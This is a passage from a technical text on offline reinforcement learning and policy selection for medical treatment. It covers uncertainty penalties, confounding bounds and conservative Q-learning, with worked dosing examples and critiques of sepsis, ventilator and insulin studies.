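When a plug-in policy is evaluated on data it was not built from, the confidence interval for its improvement often includes zero, because the policy relies on treatments that few patients received. Some recent methods therefore consider the evaluation when choosing the policy. Bastani and colleagues cite two from 2025. Their own earlier paper, *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, looks for policies likely to show a statistically significant improvement when evaluated by weighting. *Policy Learning with Confidence*, by Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues, also looks for an improvement with a statistical guarantee, instead of the highest expected outcome.

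A simple version of the idea is to choose the policy with the largest ratio of estimated improvement to standard error:

ratio = (V̂(π) − V̂(current care)) / standard error of the difference

In the original records of the dosing example, giving everyone the high dose appears to improve on current care by 8.5 points, with a standard error of 6.7, so the gain is about 1.3 standard errors. Giving everyone the standard dose appears to gain half a point, with a standard error just under half a point, or about 1.1 standard errors. Both fall short of 1.64, the usual threshold for a one-sided test at the 5% level. A hospital that required a new policy to pass this test would keep its current care. It would miss the half-point gain from the standard dose, but it would also avoid the seven or eight extra deaths per 100 patients from the high dose.

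The threshold provides the protection here, because the ratio alone still ranks the high dose first. The luck that raised the high dose's observed survival rate to 90% also lowered its estimated standard error, because outcomes vary less when nearly everyone survives. With the true standard error of about 10 points, the high dose's ratio would be 0.9, and the standard dose would rank first.

Another way to get a usable answer is to consider fewer policies. Bastani and colleagues cite work that groups similar treatments or restricts the search to simple policies. Both approaches base each estimate on more matching patients and make it less likely that a policy comes out best by chance. But a simple policy may miss real differences between patients. A policy chosen in any of these ways still needs a final estimate from data that was not used to choose it.

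## Subtracting a penalty for uncertain predictions

Checking a policy on fresh records can expose a bad choice, but it does nothing to prevent one. In the dosing example, the plug-in policy ranked the high dose first because it took an estimate from 20 patients as seriously as one from 1,500. Pessimism means choosing by a cautious lower estimate of the outcome instead of by the best guess. In its simplest form, each treatment gets a score:

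score(x, a) = f̂(x, a) − k × SE(x, a)

Here SE(x, a) is the standard error of the prediction, and k is a weight that the analyst sets. The policy gives each patient the treatment with the highest score.

| Dose | Observed survival | Estimated standard error | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.79 | 0.020 | 0.770 | 0.749 |
| Standard | 0.82 | 0.010 | 0.810 | 0.800 |
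| High | 0.90 | 0.067 | 0.833 | 0.766 |

With k = 1 the high dose still has the highest score. The standard dose, which is the right choice, overtakes it at about k = 1.4 and stays ahead at every higher weight, including k = 2.

Another hospital's 20 high-dose patients might have been luckier or unluckier. If we again ignore luck at the other two doses, about one hospital in five would switch to the high dose under the plug-in policy, one in 13 with k = 1 and one in 50 with k = 2.

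The penalty also makes the rule miss real improvements more often. If the high dose really saved 90% of patients, the plug-in policy would miss the improvement in about 13% of hospitals, and the rule with k = 2 would miss it in about 61%.

### What the rule guarantees

Write u(x, a) for the penalty, however the analyst calculates it, and suppose that it is at least as large as the prediction error for every kind of patient and every treatment. The cautious estimate L(x, a) = f̂(x, a) − u(x, a) is then never above the true outcome f(x, a), and never more than 2u(x, a) below it. Let π_L be the policy that picks the treatment with the largest L, and π\* the best possible policy. Then:

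V(π_L) ≥ average of L(x, π_L(x)) ≥ average of L(x, π\*(x)) ≥ V(π\*) − 2 × average of u(x, π\*(x))

The first inequality holds because L is never too high, the second because π_L picks the largest L for each patient, and the third because L is at most 2u too low. So the policy's true value is at least its penalised value. It falls short of the best policy's true value by at most twice the average penalty on the treatments the best policy would give.

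The plug-in policy has a weaker guarantee. Its loss can be as large as the average penalty at the best policy's treatments plus the average penalty at the treatments it chose, and it tends to choose treatments with large prediction errors. Under pessimism, the bound depends only on the penalty at the best policy's treatments. The records therefore need plenty of data on good treatments but can have almost none on the others. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, call this condition single-policy coverage and describe it as arguably the weakest assumption under which one can learn the best achievable value accurately.

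Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, proved the guarantee for sequences of decisions. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step, it uses the cautious value of the next state to compute the target, then subtracts a penalty from each Q-value. The loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's course of treatment, so a penalty of 1 percentage point at each of 18 steps still allows a loss of up to 36 points.

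"Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?" (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2021) divides the loss of any policy learned from records into parts. One part is the optimiser's curse, which arises because the same data determine both the policy and the prediction errors. A valid penalty removes it. Another part comes from prediction errors for the treatments the best policy would choose. For a class of problems with a linear structure, the paper proves that no method using only the records can avoid this part, and that subtracting a penalty comes close to the best achievable result. Programs that learn by acting often add a bonus for uncertainty instead, which encourages them to try unfamiliar actions.

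An analyst can also penalise whole policies instead of single treatments. Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, estimate each policy's value with the doubly robust formula and subtract a multiple of that estimate's standard error. The multiple grows with the variety of policies under consideration. Their guarantee requires overlap only for the best policy and doesn't depend on the form of the outcome predictor. But it assumes that the analyst knows each patient's probability of receiving each treatment, as in a randomised trial. When the analyst has to estimate those probabilities, as with hospital records, Jin, Ren and colleagues still regard overlap for every treatment as essential.

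#### A condition that is easy to break

The guarantee requires the penalty to be at least as large as the error everywhere, which isn't true in the dosing example. With k = 2, the penalty on the high dose is 13 points but the error is 16, so the cautious estimate of 0.766 is above the true value of 0.74. The standard dose is still chosen, so the shortfall does no harm in this case.

The textbook standard error is too small when nearly everyone survives, and zero when everyone does. In an earlier example, all five patients in severe shock recovered, so that group would score 100% at any value of k. Wilson's method gives the group a lower limit of 57%, below the true rate of 60%, and gives the high dose a lower limit of 70%. If hospitals ranked the doses by Wilson's limits, only about one in 400 hospitals would switch, namely those where all 20 high-dose patients survived.

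The penalty also has to be large enough for the lower limits to hold for all treatments and all kinds of patient at once, because nobody knows beforehand which estimate will be highest. A single lower limit has a 97.5% chance of being valid if k is about 2. With a simple correction, the same confidence in 100 limits together requires a k of about 3.5, and the 18,750 combinations of state and action in the AI Clinician require about 4.7. With ten patients per combination and 80% survival, the penalty would then be about 60 percentage points. Such a cautious rule mostly recommends whatever doctors did most often. In practice, analysts use smaller penalties and give up the formal guarantee.

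### Estimating the uncertainty

A survival rate has a simple standard error, but a predictor with dozens of inputs needs another measure of uncertainty. For linear models, Jin, Yang and Wang calculate the penalty with a formula that compares the features of a patient and treatment with those in the records. If each combination of patient state and treatment has its own feature, the formula reduces to β/√(n + 1), where n is the number of times the combination occurs in the records and β is a constant. A combination with 99 records then gets a tenth of the penalty of one with none.

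A Bayesian model starts with a range of plausible relationships between treatment and outcome, then uses the records to narrow it. The remaining spread, called the posterior uncertainty, can serve as the penalty. A Gaussian process is a flexible Bayesian model in which predictions for similar patients and treatments are correlated. Its uncertainty is small near the records and grows with distance from them, at a rate that depends on how smooth the analyst assumes the relationship to be.

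Neural networks have no convenient formula for the uncertainty of their predictions, so researchers often train an ensemble of networks on the same records from different random starting points. The networks usually make similar predictions where there is plenty of data and tend to extrapolate differently where there is little, so the spread of their predictions can serve as an estimate of the error. Another option, which needs less computation and no model, is to measure how far a patient and treatment are from the nearest records.

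### Penalties on simulated patients

Penalties can also go into simulations run on a fitted model. Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, made this approach popular. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization*, describe how MOPO changes the reward at each simulated step:

penalised reward = r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) must be at least as large as the model's error in the expected value of the next state. With a suitable λ, any policy's total penalised reward in the simulation is then no higher than its true total reward, so a search that maximises the penalised total is maximising a lower bound. MOReL uses a sharper cut-off, ending the simulated episode with a heavy penalty when the ensemble disagrees too much about a step. A simulated patient would then be scored as having a disastrous outcome whenever the combination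 of state and treatment was too unfamiliar.

Neither method is consistently better. Zhai and colleagues list scores for both on a standard set of robot tasks, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. With medium-quality data, MOPO scored 21 and MOReL 95 on a hopping robot, but MOPO scored 71 and MOReL 42 on a running robot.

Zhai and colleagues also argue that penalties can stop a policy from using what the model has correctly learned. In a toy task, the records covered only the region near the start, and the best rewards lay beyond it. The model's uncertainty grew with distance, so a policy trained with MOPO never reached those rewards. They propose exploring the simulation with a bonus for uncertainty, then training the final policy on those simulated episodes with the penalty restored. On the robot tasks, this did about 30% better than methods that used the penalty throughout.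 Even a policy trained entirely with the bonus did better than MOPO on some datasets.

These results are a fair objection to penalising everything unfamiliar. But the researchers could run each finished policy on the robot task to see whether the extrapolation had worked, whereas in medicine a failed extrapolation harms patients.

### Three tests on sepsis records

Several researchers have tried pessimism on the MIMIC-III records, which the AI Clinician also used. None could measure the true value of the resulting policies, so their simulations are better evidence of whether the penalty works.

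#### Lower limits from a Bayesian model

*Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Zhou, Qi and colleagues, 2023) presents a method meant to avoid choosing a penalty weight. A dynamic treatment regime is a policy for a sequence of decisions that may use the patient's whole history. The method fits a Bayesian model and finds a set of parameter values that contains the true values with a probability of, say, 95%. It then scores each treatment by the worst prediction from any parameters in the set. When there are several decisions, it starts with the last and uses the worst predictions there as the outcomes for the decision before.

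In practice, the program draws random parameter values, discards those outside the 95% set and takes the lowest prediction among the rest. The number of draws therefore partly determines how pessimistic the method is, much as a penalty weight would. With 1,000 draws, the lowest prediction is typically about 3.2 standard deviations below the average. In a model with 1,000 parameters whose predictions are linear in those parameters, the true worst case in the set would be about 33 standard deviations below. The lowest prediction falls only slowly as draws are added, however, and Zhou and colleagues report that their results are not very sensitive to the number of draws.

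Their simulations used 500 to 3,000 patients and 50 repetitions of each setting. When the simulated doctors had rarely given the inferior treatments, both the Bayesian method and the 2020 algorithm by Jin, Yang and Wang beat ordinary Q-learning. When the records covered all treatments well, the 2020 algorithm penalised too much and did worse in the single-decision tests, while the Bayesian method did about as well as ordinary Q-learning.

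For the sepsis test, the reward was the negative of the SOFA score, a measure of organ failure. The model used 47 patient features and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The Bayesian policy had a higher average reward, estimated by importance sampling, than ordinary Q-learning and conservative Q-learning. But Zhou and colleagues ran conservative Q-learning with its default settings, so the comparison may understate how well it can perform. Like the doctors, the Bayesian policy mostly recommended no vasopressor. For fluid, it mostly recommended either none or the highest of the five levels, whereas the doctors had used a range of doses. A clinician would hardly call a policy that switches between these extremes cautious, even if the records contain enough examples of both.

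#### POLAR

*POLAR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines the simulated approach with patients' full histories. It fits a separate model for each stage to predict how patients change, subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever those predictions are uncertain, and improves the policy step by step in the penalised simulation.

The guarantee has the same form as before, with an extra term for imperfect optimisation. With a linear model, the number of patients needed for a given accuracy grows with the fourth power of the number of stages, so going from 3 stages to 18 would take about 1,300 times as many patients. Zhang and colleagues prove that no other method can do better by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case for such models.

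POLAR was tested on a simulated problem with three stages and two treatments, using between 50 and 20,000 patients and 100 repetitions of each setting. The simulated doctors gave the best treatment with a probability of 95%, 75% or 55%. At 95%, every penalty tested gave better results than no penalty, whatever the number of patients. Because the doctors rarely chose the worse treatment, the model had few examples of it and could easily overrate it. At 55%, both treatments were well represented and large penalties made the results worse, especially with few patients. The differences faded as the number of patients grew, because the uncertainty shrank.

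This result is encouraging because the 95% case is closest to medicine. But the simulated data always contained many examples of the best policy's treatments, which is the condition under which the penalty should work in theory. If doctors rarely gave the best treatment, the penalty would lower its score.

For the sepsis test, Zhang and colleagues used the first three decision points of 16,265 patients and again rewarded low SOFA scores. They split the patients in half 200 times, learned policies on one half and scored them on the other by importance sampling. Penalty weights of 5, 10 and 20 all scored higher than no penalty, with 20 scoring best, but a weight of 50 did worse. POLAR also scored above MOPO and ordinary Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning recommended very large vasopressor doses at the first stage, which Zhang and colleagues consider dangerous. POLAR raised the doses at later stages,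 as the doctors did.

The 200 splits reuse the same patients, so they are much weaker evidence than 200 separate datasets. They also all share any confounding in the records.

#### Distance from the nearest records

*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) adds a distance penalty to implicit Q-learning, an algorithm that never needs to score treatments outside the records. The method calculates the average distance from each recorded combination of state and treatment to the ten nearest others. The 30% with the smallest average distances get no penalty, and the rest get one that increases with distance. The method calculates the penalties only once, before training, so it is almost as fast as ordinary implicit Q-learning.

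On the hopping robot, the average score rose from 80 to 99, and the standard deviation over five runs fell from 22 to 5. On two other robots the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

The sepsis result is much weaker evidence. Wanjari measures improvement over the doctors' decisions as a difference in predicted value, using the Q-function that each algorithm had learned. The penalised policy scored 0.0138 and the original algorithm scored −0.0169. A policy that always chose the treatment with the largest Q could never score below zero on this measure, even if it harmed patients. The penalised policy also agreed with doctors more often near the end of a stay (86% against 75%), though less often overall (64% against 69%). The figures for the end of a stay include patients who died, and Wanjari does not estimate survival.

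The theoretical argument starts from the idea that outcomes can't change too abruptly. Suppose that the true outcome changes by at most L\* per unit of distance, that the prediction changes by at most L̂, and that predictions are within ε of the truth at every record. At a distance d from the nearest record, the error is then at most:

(L̂ + L\*) × d + ε

Wanjari proves that subtracting a large enough multiple of the distance from the Q-function makes the estimate a lower bound. This distance is zero for any combination already in the records. The proof doesn't cover the algorithm, which subtracts a different distance from the reward, and only for recorded combinations.

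Nobody knows L\* for patients either. Distance also depends on how the measurements are scaled. Dividing each by its standard deviation makes a difference of one standard deviation in age count as much as one in lactate, a sign of poor circulation, although lactate may matter far more to the choice of drug.

### Setting the weight without trying it on patients

In a simulation, a researcher can try several penalty weights and keep the one whose policy does best. The best weight varies widely. It was 50 in one POLAR simulation with 200 patients, but 50 was too high on the sepsis records. The scales of the reward and the uncertainty differ between datasets, so their weights aren't directly comparable, and a hospital can't simply copy one from a published study.

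Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing the weight by cross-validation, which repeatedly learns policies from part of the records and scores them on the rest. With patients, those scores have to come from off-policy evaluation, so choosing the weight with the best score can exploit errors in that evaluation. If the chosen weight is wrong, it is probably too small, because a small weight allows the policy to choose rare treatments. Its validation score is then noisier than a cautious policy's and more likely to be the highest by luck.

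Zhou and colleagues instead set a confidence level, which avoids comparing noisy scores. But this makes the method rely more on the model and on what the analyst assumed before seeing the data. If the model is wrong, a 95% limit may hold much less than 95% of the time.

A hospital can also check how its choice changes with the weight, k. In the dosing example, the standard dose is chosen at every k above 1.4. Someone who wants at least 95% confidence in each lower limit needs a k of 1.64 or more, so they would choose the standard dose whichever exact value they used. If the choice kept changing as k rose from 1.5 to 3, the records would contain too little data to support any of the candidates.

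### Confident and wrong

A penalty can only protect against errors that the uncertainty estimate detects. In the earlier example with a straight line and a peak at 0.99, the predicted outcome at the maximum dose was 0.995 and the true outcome was 0. The data was unlimited and covered every dose, so the standard error and the distance to the nearest record were both zero, and an ensemble of straight lines would agree perfectly. Disagreement within an ensemble measures how much the fit depends on chance, but all the members can share an error that comes from the form of the model.

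One response is to combine different kinds of model. A flexible curve would fit the collapse at the maximum dose, and its disagreement with the straight line would produce a large penalty there. This works only if at least one of the models can represent the true relationship and the records cover that region.

Another reply is to use a better measure of uncertainty for the same model. In the ridge regression example, the model overrated the rare drug A for frail patients, and an ensemble built by refitting it to new samples would detect nothing. But ridge regression gives the same predictions as a Bayesian model in which each coefficient starts out normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation τ. The records determine little more than the sum of the two fitness coefficients, so for a patient whose fitness is x, the posterior standard deviation of the prediction for drug A is:

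|x| × τ / √2

For a patient two standard deviations below average fitness, with b and τ both equal to 10 points, the prediction for drug A is −10 with a standard deviation of 14, and the prediction for drug B is −20 with almost no uncertainty. Subtracting one standard deviation lowers drug A's score to −24, so the patient gets drug B. The Bayesian penalty therefore prevents an error that the ensemble misses. But if the analyst had set τ at 2 points, drug A's score would be about −13, and the patient would still get drug A.

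That dependence on assumptions is greatest where data are scarce. Held-out records can test whether a penalty is large enough, but only for treatments that doctors gave. Suppose again that 95 of every 100 patients received drug A and 5 received drug B. A penalty that is large enough for everyone on A but too small for everyone on B would still pass a test that requires it to cover the error for 95% of patients, even though B is the drug that a search is most likely to overrate.

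Confounding is a worse problem, because it can affect common treatments. In the example with unrecorded severity, the survival estimates are 0.664 with the vasopressor and 0.820 without it, with standard errors of about 0.021 and 0.017. With k = 2, the scores are 0.622 and 0.786, so the rule withholds the drug from everyone, although giving it to everyone would raise survival from 70% to 76%. Increasing k would not correct this, because the drug has both the lower estimate and the larger standard error. With 100 times as many records, the penalties would shrink to a tenth of their size, but the rule would still withhold the drug.

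This is consistent with the theorem by Jin and colleagues, which assumes that, for patients in a given recorded state, what follows a treatment has the same probabilities whether the doctors in the records or a new policy chose it. That assumption fails when the doctors acted on information the records leave out.

### Bounds that allow for hidden confounding

A more cautious kind of lower bound allows for unrecorded differences between patients. The economist Charles Manski developed the most cautious version around 1990. It assumes nothing about how people would have fared with a treatment they did not receive. In the vasopressor example, 410 of the 500 untreated patients survived. If the other 500 had also gone untreated, any number of them, from none to all, might have survived, so survival without the drug lies between 0.41 and 0.91. By the same reasoning, survival with the drug lies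 between 0.33 and 0.83. The true values, 0.70 and 0.76, fall inside these ranges, but the ranges overlap too much to show which policy is better. With two treatments and a yes-or-no outcome, such ranges never rule out that the treatments are equally good.

To get a narrower range, an analyst has to assume a limit on how strong the hidden confounding can be. In 2006, Zhiqiang Tan proposed assuming that unrecorded information changes the odds of receiving a treatment by at most a factor of Λ in either direction. In the example, the recorded odds are even, so each untreated patient would normally stand for two people. With Λ = 4, each may stand for as few as 1.25 or as many as 5, provided the total is still 1,000.

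Survival without the drug is lowest if each of the 90 untreated patients who died counts for 5 people. That makes 450 deaths and 550 survivors, so survival is 0.55. If each death counts for only 1.25 people, survival is 0.89. The same calculation gives a range of 0.415 to 0.79 with the drug.

In 2018, Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou used this approach to choose policies. Their method keeps current care unless some policy improves on it even in that policy's worst case. In the example, the hospital knows directly from its records that survival under current care is 0.742. Neither policy is sure to beat that, so the hospital keeps its current care. It avoids the 4-point loss from withholding the drug but misses the 2-point gain from giving it to everyone.

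Λ = 4 is correct here because the odds of treatment were one to four for milder cases and four to one for severe ones. A real hospital can't calculate Λ from its records, but it can work out how large Λ would have to be to change the decision. Ignoring sampling error, withholding the drug appears certain to beat current care only if Λ is below about 1.9. Doctors who know why their colleagues start vasopressors could judge whether unrecorded severity might double the odds of treatment. Analysts sometimes gauge a plausible Λ by removing a recorded measurement, such as lactate, and checking how much the odds change, though a hidden factor may affect treatment more than any recorded one.

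These ranges widen quickly over a sequence of decisions, so even slight doubts about each decision can leave a very wide range for the policy as a whole. If the recorded odds are even at every step and Λ is only 1.1, the largest possible weight for a patient's record after 18 steps is 5.6 times the smallest.

Another approach uses an instrumental variable, a source of variation in treatment that has nothing to do with the patient. If one intensive care team starts vasopressors earlier than another, and patients reach the two teams by chance, comparing the teams can reveal the drug's effect even when severity is unrecorded. Fu, Qi and colleagues combined this idea with pessimism for sequences of decisions in 2022. The comparison requires that the teams affect survival only through their use of vasopressors, but a team that starts them early may well do other things differently too.

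## Training the predictor to score unfamiliar treatments low

Conservative training teaches the predictor to give a low score to any treatment that the search would favour but few patients in the records received. Unlike an uncertainty penalty, it does not need an estimate of how wrong each prediction might be. Such estimates are often poor for neural networks.

### Conservative Q-learning

The best-known method comes from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. It adds one term to the usual training of a Q-function, which takes fewer than 20 lines of code. Training then minimises this loss:

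loss = ½ × average of (Q(s, a) − target)² + α × average of [log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Both averages are taken over the records, where a is the treatment the doctors gave in state s. The sum Σ runs over every available treatment a′. For a single decision, the target is the patient's outcome, and for a sequence of decisions, it is the Q-learning target. The weight α sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the learning rate.

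The squared error is the ordinary fitting loss, which pulls each score towards the outcomes in the records. The term log Σ exp Q, known as log-sum-exp, is a smooth stand-in for the largest score. Making it smaller pushes every score down, and the highest scores get the most push. Treatment a receives this share:

p(a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)

The last term, −Q(s, a), pushes up the score of each treatment that doctors gave, with a strength equal to b(a), the treatment's share of the records for that state. A treatment with a high score and few records is therefore pushed down more than up.

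A treatment that no patient received gets only the downward push. If each treatment's score were stored separately in a table, this one would fall without limit. A neural network produces all the scores from the same parameters, so fitting the other treatments limits how far it falls. When there are several decisions in sequence, the training targets for earlier treatments use the lowered scores of later ones, which stops an overrated later treatment from inflating the earlier scores.

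### The dosing example

The dosing example has only one kind of patient and one decision. Setting the slope of the loss to zero gives each dose's score:

score(a) = observed survival(a) − α × (p(a) / b(a) − 1)

With α = 0.005, the scores are as follows.

| Dose | Share of records, b | Share of downward push, p | Observed survival | Conservative score | True survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.208 | 0.333 | 0.790 | 0.787 | 0.80 |
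| Standard | 0.781 | 0.345 | 0.820 | 0.823 | 0.82 |
| High | 0.010 | 0.321 | 0.900 | 0.751 | 0.74 |

The high dose's score drops by 15 points to last place, and the hospital chooses the standard dose. Each of the three doses gets about a third of the downward push, but the fitting loss weights each dose by its number of patients, so it does little to counter the push on the high dose, which only 20 patients received. The standard dose overtakes the high dose once α exceeds about 0.0025.

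If high-dose patients' outcomes varied by chance from hospital to hospital, about one hospital in 400 would still switch to the high dose, the same as with Wilson's limits.

At any penalty weight, the average score over the doses the doctors actually gave is 0.815, exactly the survival rate under their care. The penalty lowers the scores of rarely given doses and raises those of common ones, so the standard dose scores slightly above its observed survival rate.

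### What the lower bound covers

Kumar and colleagues prove that if the loss contains only the downward push, and its weight is large enough to outweigh the sampling error, every score is below its true value. Adding the upward push makes the scores less pessimistic but removes that guarantee. They prove that, in each recorded state, the average score of the treatments the policy would give is still at most their true average value.

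Individual scores can still be too high, as those for the standard and high doses are in the table. The proof for the log-sum-exp version applies to a policy that picks treatments at random with probabilities p and changes slowly during training. The hospital's policy instead always picks the treatment with the highest score, and its predicted value of 0.823 is still slightly above its true value of 0.820.

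Even a poor policy can have a valid lower bound on its value, so another theorem compares the learned policy with the behaviour policy, which is the one doctors followed. With high probability, the learned policy is worse by at most a certain margin. This margin widens when there are few records or when the learned policy departs far from what doctors did, so with little data the theorem may allow a considerable loss. All of these results also assume no confounding.

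The method did well on simulated robots, where the researchers could run each finished policy. On three tasks whose records mixed random and expert behaviour, Kumar and colleagues report scores of 93, 91 and 111, on a scale where an expert scores 100. The best of five other methods scored 53, 3 and 11. On records from a single mediocre policy, the advantage mostly disappeared. Doctors don't treat patients at random, so gains as large as those on the mixed records are unlikely with hospital records, even though these also combine the habits of many people.

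"Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" compared predicted with actual returns on three tasks. Conservative Q-learning's predictions were too low on all three, as intended, while methods that took the lowest prediction from an ensemble of networks tended to overestimate the returns.

### Searching for overrated inputs

When a treatment is continuous, a program can't list every option and lower its score. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) addresses the same problem for one-off designs such as proteins, materials and robot bodies. Its method searches for the inputs that an optimiser would exploit and trains the predictor to score them lower.

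Each round of training runs the usual step-by-step search from recorded designs, taking 50 steps, to find others whose predictions are likely to be inflated. Training then minimises:

loss = ½ × average squared error + α × (average prediction at the designs found − average prediction at the recorded designs)

The search and the training alternate, so training repeatedly corrects the predictor where it has come to predict too high. The final search starts from the best recorded design and again takes 50 steps, which keeps it within the region where training has made the predictions conservative.

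According to the paper's introduction, such models never overestimate designs close to the data, but the theorem is weaker. It covers only the average over the designs the search finds, requires a large enough α, and assumes that the true outcome changes smoothly. The smoothness assumption can fail in one of the method's applications because, as Kim and colleagues point out, changing a single amino acid can abruptly alter a protein's properties.

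On seven design tasks, the conservative method's normalised score averaged 0.985, compared with 0.852 for the next best method and 0.750 for the same search with an ordinary predictor. The conservative method improved on the best recorded design in every task. When the task was to design a four-legged robot, the search with the ordinary predictor ended at 0.293, although the best recorded design scored 0.565. But in a task on DNA binding, the search with the ordinary predictor scored 0.977 and the conservative method 0.945.

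Each method proposed 128 designs per task and was scored only on the best one. That score is useful to a laboratory that can make 128 proteins and keep one, but it is little help in judging a treatment policy, because patients would also receive the other 127.

Conservative training also needs a predictor flexible enough to lower its predictions in one region without changing them elsewhere. The earlier example used a straight-line predictor, and the true outcome peaked at 0.9 of the maximum dose. If the search reaches the maximum dose each time, conservative training gives the line a slope of 0.95 − 1.5α. With α = 0.3, the prediction at the maximum dose falls from 0.95 to 0.5. This is still the highest prediction on the line, so the search chooses that dose, where the true outcome is 0. Once α passes about 0.63, the line is flat and the predicted outcome is the same at every dose.

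#### Penalising sharp predictors

The 50 steps cover only part of the region where a predictor may be wrong. Later methods instead penalise sharpness, meaning how much the model's predictions change when its parameters change slightly. *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) adds random noise to the parameters and measures how often the average prediction on the recorded data moves by more than a set amount. *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses the largest change in the average prediction within a small distance of the current parameters, which it approximates as that distance times the length of the average prediction's gradient with respect to the parameters.

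The reasoning is that if a small change in the parameters would produce the true relationship, and small changes barely affect the predictions, the predictions must already be close to the truth. The penalty can be added to most existing methods, and the 2025 paper reports improvements of up to 9.6% on design tasks.

But the argument depends on the model being able to represent the truth, which the straight line can't. The line's average prediction over the records is half its slope, so raising the slope by 0.1 raises that average by 0.05, whatever the slope was. Every line is therefore equally sharp, so either penalty would leave the fit unchanged.

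### Ventilators, blood pressure and insulin

#### DeepVent

Conservative Q-learning has had several medical applications. *Liver transplant donor-recipient matching with offline reinforcement learning* applies it to matching donated livers to recipients. In *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2022) used it to train DeepVent, a system for choosing ventilator settings, on the MIMIC-III records. DeepVent covers the first 72 hours of ventilation in four-hour steps and uses 36 variables to describe the patient. It chooses among seven levels for each of three settings (the volume of each breath, the pressure left in the lungs after breathing out, and the oxygen concentration), which gives 343 possible actions. The final reward is +1 if the patient survives 90 days and −1 otherwise, and smaller, earlier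 rewards are based on a score of how ill the patient is.

Kondrup and colleagues estimated the policies' values by fitted Q evaluation, counting only the final reward. For the doctors they used the actual outcomes.

| Policy | Estimated value |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.502 |
| Imitation of the doctors | 0.572 |
| DeepVent without the smaller rewards | 0.729 |
| DeepVent | 0.743 |

If we ignore the discount, the last figure corresponds to a mortality of about 13%, compared with 25% under the doctors. One reason to doubt that reduction is that a network trained only to copy the doctors scores 0.07 above them. Copying may remove some unusual bad decisions, but part of that difference could be an evaluation error, and DeepVent's score could contain a similar one.

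Another problem is that training probably gave survival much less weight than the evaluation did. Training used a discount factor of 0.75 per step, chosen by a grid search, which tries combinations of settings. For a patient ventilated for the full 72 hours, survival then keeps less than 1% of its weight at the first decision. The doctors' value of 0.502 would be impossible with that discount unless most patients' records lasted only a few steps, so the evaluation probably used a milder one.

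The recommendations are better evidence that the penalty worked as designed. Double Q-learning, trained on the same records, often recommended breath volumes above 15 ml per kg of ideal body weight, which doctors rarely use and which studies link to lung injury and death. DeepVent mostly chose 5 to 7.5 ml per kg, within the usual range. It also kept to the low pressures that doctors prefer, while double Q-learning chose pressures across the whole range.

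Fitted Q evaluation gave the double Q-learning policy an average value above 1, although no patient can score more than 1. The excess was larger for patients with at least one extreme measurement. DeepVent's average stayed below 1 for both groups, which Kondrup and colleagues take as a sign of reliability. However, the impossible values came from the evaluation method, so they also show that fitted Q evaluation can be badly wrong about unusual treatments. A value below 1 may still be too high. Kondrup and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are estimates and call for tests in simulators or clinics.

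A more recent ventilation paper, *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), combines conservative Q-learning with a network that reads the patient's history, and tests the policy on a digital twin. Testing on the twin avoids scoring the policy with a second Q-function, but the result depends on how well the twin reproduces a real patient's lungs.

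#### Vasopressors and fluids

*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) compares several methods for dosing vasopressors and fluids. Estimated mortality is 4.86% under conservative Q-learning and 6.32% under standard care. The estimates for three modified versions of the method are 4.81%, 5.17% and 5.53%.

These are again estimates from past records. The standard deviation of 0.54 points for conservative Q-learning comes from five training runs with different random starts, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary with other patients. By the study's measure of smoothness, a model-based method in the same comparison changed fluid doses about 250 times as much as doctors did. That method has no mortality estimate.

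#### Insulin for virtual patients

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, used a simulator to test learned policies directly on 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. The American drug regulator accepts this simulator in place of animal studies. A program trained in the simulator stood in for a competent clinician and produced the records, making decisions at irregular intervals. The researchers trained conservative Q-learning, implicit Q-learning and an imitation method on the original records and on versions with regular time steps.

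Conservative Q-learning clearly beat the simulated clinician when trained on the original records. All three methods did worse than the clinician when trained on four-hour averages, with performance up to 60% lower than with the original records. Fitted Q evaluation on the averaged records did not reveal the problem, and predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved.

Averaging can make cause and effect look reversed, as with blood pressure in the AI Clinician's four-hour steps. A rise in glucose, for example, can look like a result of the insulin given to treat it. In real intensive care records, Frost and colleagues found such reversals in over 70% of cases where a measurement and the response to it fell in the same interval. A conservative penalty doesn't prevent this error, because the false sequences are common in the averaged records and so count as familiar.

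The simulated patients are simpler than real ones, and the intervals between decisions were random, whereas doctors act faster when a patient deteriorates. The size of the loss may therefore differ in practice, but DeepVent also uses four-hour steps.

### Rare treatments and wrong predictions

The conservative penalty depends on how often doctors gave a treatment and how high its score is, and takes no account of how accurate the score is. Kumar and colleagues show this with a version that directs the whole downward push at the policy's own choices. For a policy that always gives treatment a, the penalty in each state is:

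α × (1 / b(a) − 1)

The penalty is α for a treatment that half the patients received and 95α for one that one patient in 96 received, and its formula does not include outcomes.

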